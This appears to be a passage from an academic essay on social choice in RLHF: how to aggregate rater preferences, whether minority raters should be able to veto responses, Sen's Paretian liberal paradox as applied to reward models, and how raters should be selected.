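Estimation errors add further costs. With n comparisons per rater, the most anyone can gain by misreporting shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, provided that the comparisons cover the range of possible policies. For d features, and leaving out logarithms and the effect of coverage, the bound on the loss in average reward has the form

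C₁ · √(d/k) + C₂ · k · √(d/n)

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first term is the cost of using medians instead of averages. It is supposed to vanish as the pool grows, but that requires the median and the average of raters' weights to converge, which need not happen when opinion is skewed. If 90% of raters give a feature a weight of −0.1 and the other 10% give it a weight of 1, the average is 0.01 and the median is −0.1. Then the method would push the feature in the wrong direction however many raters took part.

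The second term grows with the number of raters because the method must estimate each person's weights. If the number of raters doubles, each rater would have to judge four times as many comparisons to keep the term constant, or eight times as many in total. That is hard to achieve in crowd work where a few people supply most of the labels, since everyone else may judge too few comparisons for the method to estimate their weights reliably.

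## Should any raters be able to block?

Developers can give a minority blocking power on purpose, or create it by accident through workloads, sampling or the choice of loss. Whether a minority should have this power depends partly on why the developers consulted raters. Coyne describes three roles for raters (extending the developers' judgment, supplying evidence and holding authority), and each leads to a different answer.

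### What each role allows

Raters who only extend the developers' judgment cannot veto the developers' decisions. In Coyne's account, developers who think such a rater misjudged a case have no reason not to overrule the rater. Developers may choose to drop any item that one rater flags, but they can end that practice whenever they like.

Raters who supply evidence about a fact deserve weight according to their reliability. Suppose the question is whether the blunt answer about fasting, A, would endanger readers, and the developers start from even odds. If raters make mistakes independently, the best weight for a rater who is right with probability p is

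log( p / (1 − p) )

If votes are weighted by the log-odds that each rater is right, a nurse who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and a rater who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The nurse therefore outweighs seven such raters but not eight. A veto would need an infinite weight, which only a rater who is never wrong could get.

One rater can still decide the outcome when one kind of error is much worse than the other. If nine of the raters who are right 60% of the time call answer A safe and the nurse calls it dangerous, the chance that it is dangerous is 33%. If giving a dangerous answer is 20 times as bad as hedging a safe one, the developers should hedge whenever that chance exceeds about 5%, so the nurse blocks A. If the tenth rater were no more reliable than the other nine, the chance would be 3.8% and A would not be blocked.

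Coyne adds that often only the people in a situation can foresee how a decision will harm them. A pool of raters judging harm therefore needs variety more than proportional representation, and a lone dissenter may be the only one who can see the problem. But if raters are asked what a community believes, a lone dissenter shows only that the belief isn't unanimous.

A rater's standing matters, apart from what the rater knows, only when the rater's role is to exercise authority, and Coyne finds it implausible that a lone rater has such authority. A pool of raters can acquire some authority if it is a random or representative selection of the public and the developers agree to be bound by it. Coyne compares such a pool to a "mini-legislature". Its members have a claim to be heard and counted, but whether a few of them can block depends on the pool's voting rule, which needs its own moral defence.

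The fasting prompt involves more than one role. Whether five days without food endangers a healthy adult is a question of fact. Reasonable people persistently disagree about how much risk to readers is worth taking for a direct answer, and Coyne would leave such questions to the developers or to a representative pool. He recommends separate pipelines, using the developers' own judgment for tone, evidence for medication doses and authority for political controversies. A nurse could then block a wrong dose without also controlling the tone. Someone must still decide how much each pipeline counts when they conflict, and Coyne notes that this decision could fall under any of the three roles.

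### Two personal decisions that clash

Rights to block can conflict even if each covers only one personal matter. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, the economist Sen (1970) started from the complaint that majority decisions are illiberal. If you want pink walls in your home, society should let you have them even if most people would prefer white.

His example concerns two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once banned for obscenity. Prude wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would rather Prude had to.

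| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose each person decides only whether to read the book themselves. Prude chooses not to and Lewd chooses to, so Lewd gets the book. But both would have preferred that Prude read it. If unanimity also rules out Lewd reading it, no outcome is left. Sen proved that no method can give two people one such right each, respect unanimity, and work for every combination of preferences.

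A reward model runs into this with even weaker rights. Suppose each person holds only a pairwise veto, which allows ties, and only on their own pair. Writing L, N and P for Lewd, nobody and Prude reading the book, the scores would have to satisfy

r(L) ≥ r(N) ≥ r(P) > r(L)

which is impossible. The earlier conflict between vetoes involved raters who could use them on every pair of responses, but here one pair each is enough.

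Hillinger and Lapham objected that freedom of choice deserves no special status once a choice affects other people's welfare. Sen (1971) replied that liberalism would then protect an act only as long as nobody objected to it, and so would not address minority rights or privacy. Later writers tried to resolve the problem through agreements. For example, Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promises not to, and both would be better off, but raters who never meet can't make that kind of agreement.

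### Does the theorem rule out a shared reward model?

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies the theorem to RLHF. In his version, the personal matter might be a rater's own definition of harmlessness, such as avoiding certain stereotypes. He concludes that no democratic method can let more than one rater build private ethical preferences into a model regardless of what the others want. He therefore argues that developers can't align one model with everyone, and recommends building separate models for particular tasks and user groups.

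Mishra's example doesn't produce the clash between liberal values and unanimity. Two raters judge three statements about a political party: that it is fascist (1), that it isn't (2), and that the matter is complicated (3). One ranks them 3, 1, 2 and the other 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that liberal values put 3 above 1 and 2 above 3. The raters agree only in preferring 3 to 1, which is consistent with that ranking. To recreate the conflict between Prude and Lewd, the second rater would have to rank the statements 1, 2, 3, putting first the claim that this rater is supposed to reject.

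A bad example doesn't refute the theorem, but the theorem probably doesn't apply here. Mapping Ignorance explains the idea of rights behind it as a society's agreement that some choices are yours alone, whatever other people prefer. That idea fits a user who sets the tone of their own assistant, but not a rater who judges an answer for strangers, because the answer is no more that rater's private business than anyone else's.

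Mishra also infers that any model trained this way will be misaligned with every user in some respect. The theorem shows only that every method fails for some combination of preferences, and actual users may not have that combination.

Narrower models are a weaker remedy than Mishra suggests, because the theorem can apply to as few as two people. Dividing users into groups helps if the members of each group agree on the matter in question or don't care about one another's private choices. Mishra imagines a classroom assistant that avoids language its users consider racist, but pupils in one classroom can disagree about which language that is. His other recommendation, that developers publish their voting rules, doesn't depend on the theorem. Outsiders need to know the rule to tell who can block a response.

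### Why let a minority block?

The main reason to let raters block is to protect against serious harm. A majority can outvote a minority on something that matters little to the majority and a great deal to the minority. In the fasting example, A, the direct answer, wins a majority vote because six raters mildly prefer it, even though the other four gravely fear it will cause harm. If A is blocked, the six still get their second choice, B, the hedged answer, whereas A is the last choice of the four.

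That makes B broadly acceptable, which matters when everyone must live with the same answer. Under majority rule, the losers must accept defeat, and Coyne notes that the usual defence of the rule is more persuasive when they have other chances to win. If nine raters' opinions on each prompt were independent coin flips, each rater would be on the winning side 64% of the time. If they instead form fixed camps of five and four, the five win every dispute. A reward model trained on majority verdicts would then give the four no influence on any disputed pair.

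Opponents can reply that this argument supports protection from harm, whereas a veto also covers dislike. A rater who finds A slightly curt could block it as easily as one who thinks it's dangerous. Defenders could limit the veto to raters who name the harm they fear, but then someone has to judge which harms are serious. If the developers do that, raters are again extending the developers' judgment.

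One person rated the same greeting anywhere from 10 to 100, so it is also unclear how much weight a single objection deserves. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, genuine preferences tend to be stable over time, hold across equivalent wordings, and fit with the person's related attitudes. Developers could therefore ask the rater again, in different words, before letting an objection block anything. This would be practical if few objections reached that stage, and it would filter out stray clicks without discarding sincere dissent.

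### What a veto costs everyone else

When every rater has a veto, only responses that nobody objects to survive. Adding raters usually makes results more representative, but here it also makes them blander. Suppose each rater has a 10% chance of objecting to a lively answer and a 1% chance of objecting to a dull one, and that the objections are independent. With ten raters, the lively answer survives 35% of the time and the dull one 90%. With a hundred, the dull answer survives 37% of the time and the lively one about three times in 100,000.

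Defenders can answer that blocking should take more than one person. If blocking required more than a quarter of the hundred raters, the lively answer would almost always survive. But a minority of 5% would then have no protection, however serious its objection. Proportional blocking makes the same trade more flexibly, while worst-group rules keep both the protection and the risk of blandness.

A veto rule also needs a default that stays in place when raters block a change, and the choice of default can decide the result. For example, if the pool starts from one response and moves to another only if no rater objects, a single objection keeps the starting response.

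| Default | Move to A, the blunt answer | Move to B, the hedged answer | Move to C, the refusal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | The six object | The six object | A |
| B | The four object | – | Everyone objects | B |
| C | The four object | Nobody objects | – | B |

The results would be the same in the nine-and-one variant. So the veto protects the cautious raters only if the developers don't start from the blunt answer. If they do, any one of the six can block a change from it.

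The refusal loses here only because all ten raters prefer B. If the developers had sampled just A and C and started from C, a single cautious rater could have imposed a refusal that the other nine ranked last. Refusing can also do harm, because someone who is going to fast anyway would get no warning about who shouldn't try it. If a veto is meant to prevent harm, raters need to be able to veto refusals too, and the developers then need another way to choose when every response is blocked.

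Hired raters also have no mandate from the people who will use the model. Mishra reports that about half of OpenAI's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and suspects that low labour costs explain it. Giving each rater a veto would protect only the views that happened to be in the pool. Defenders of the veto reply, with good reason, that the majority of a hired pool has no mandate either. So a win for either the objector or the majority shouldn't be treated as democratic, and a hired rater's objection should be judged by its value as evidence.

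Developers could also use a veto to avoid blame. Coyne warns that they may describe raters as independent judges or representatives but keep most of the control, so that the raters appear responsible for harm. A developer who picks the raters, the responses and the default keeps most of the control, even if every rater has a veto. Publishing all three along with the voting rule would make that control easier to see.

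### Who should be asked?

Conitzer and colleagues start from everyone a system will affect, including those, such as small children and animals, who can't easily state their preferences and might need people to speak for them. They propose that developers who can't ask everyone pick a representative group, perhaps with the methods used to select citizens' assemblies. The people affected could instead elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust, who may delegate it further.

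The way raters are chosen affects who can block. A small random panel can miss a minority altogether. A panel of 40, about the size of the InstructGPT team, has a 67% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 members. Elections can guarantee such a group a seat if the rules reserve one. Delegation can concentrate power. If three of ten people delegate to a fourth, that person speaks for 40% of the pool, which is enough to block one of three responses under the proportional veto core.

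Conitzer and colleagues also describe a way to separate the people who supply labels from the people whose views count. Developers would train a model to predict how someone with given characteristics would rate a response, then combine its predictions for a simulated sample of the affected population. This would correct for an unrepresentative group of raters only if the characteristics predict opinions well. In the PluriHarms data, such characteristics predicted harm ratings poorly, so a simulated minority might not object where the real one would.

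Conitzer and colleagues suggest that developers might give more weight to experienced raters, or less to raters who influence one another. They leave open whether democratic norms should apply at all. Unequal weights are easy to defend when raters supply evidence, but much harder to defend when their authority comes from representing the public equally.

### When one answer has to serve everyone

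Developers can often avoid the dispute by using more than one reward. Conitzer and colleagues compare the situation to a group choosing a restaurant. If opinion is badly split, people can eat in different places. Developers could likewise build separate systems for different countries, or collect feedback first and then group people who agree. A group that feels badly served could also pool its resources and build its own system.

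A single system can vary its answers instead. Conitzer and colleagues point out that always giving the same reply to a controversial question will leave out something that matters to one side. They suggest either drawing replies from a probability distribution or listing several replies in one response that together represent people's views. A list works well for a question about politics or taste. For the fasting question, it could include both the blunt answer and the warnings, but it can't combine an answer with a refusal, because a model that gives the information hasn't refused. If a random draw gives 60% of users the blunt answer, fewer people are at risk than if everyone gets it, but the four raters' objection still applies to each user who does.

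Separate systems have drawbacks too. Conitzer and colleagues warn that such systems may divide people unnecessarily, and that systems with different goals may conflict when they interact. A national government may also need one system for all its citizens.

Dangerous information requires a common decision for another reason. If one group's model explains how to make a nerve agent, nobody is safer because every other group's model refuses. The groups would need a rule that binds all their models and would have to agree on who could block it.
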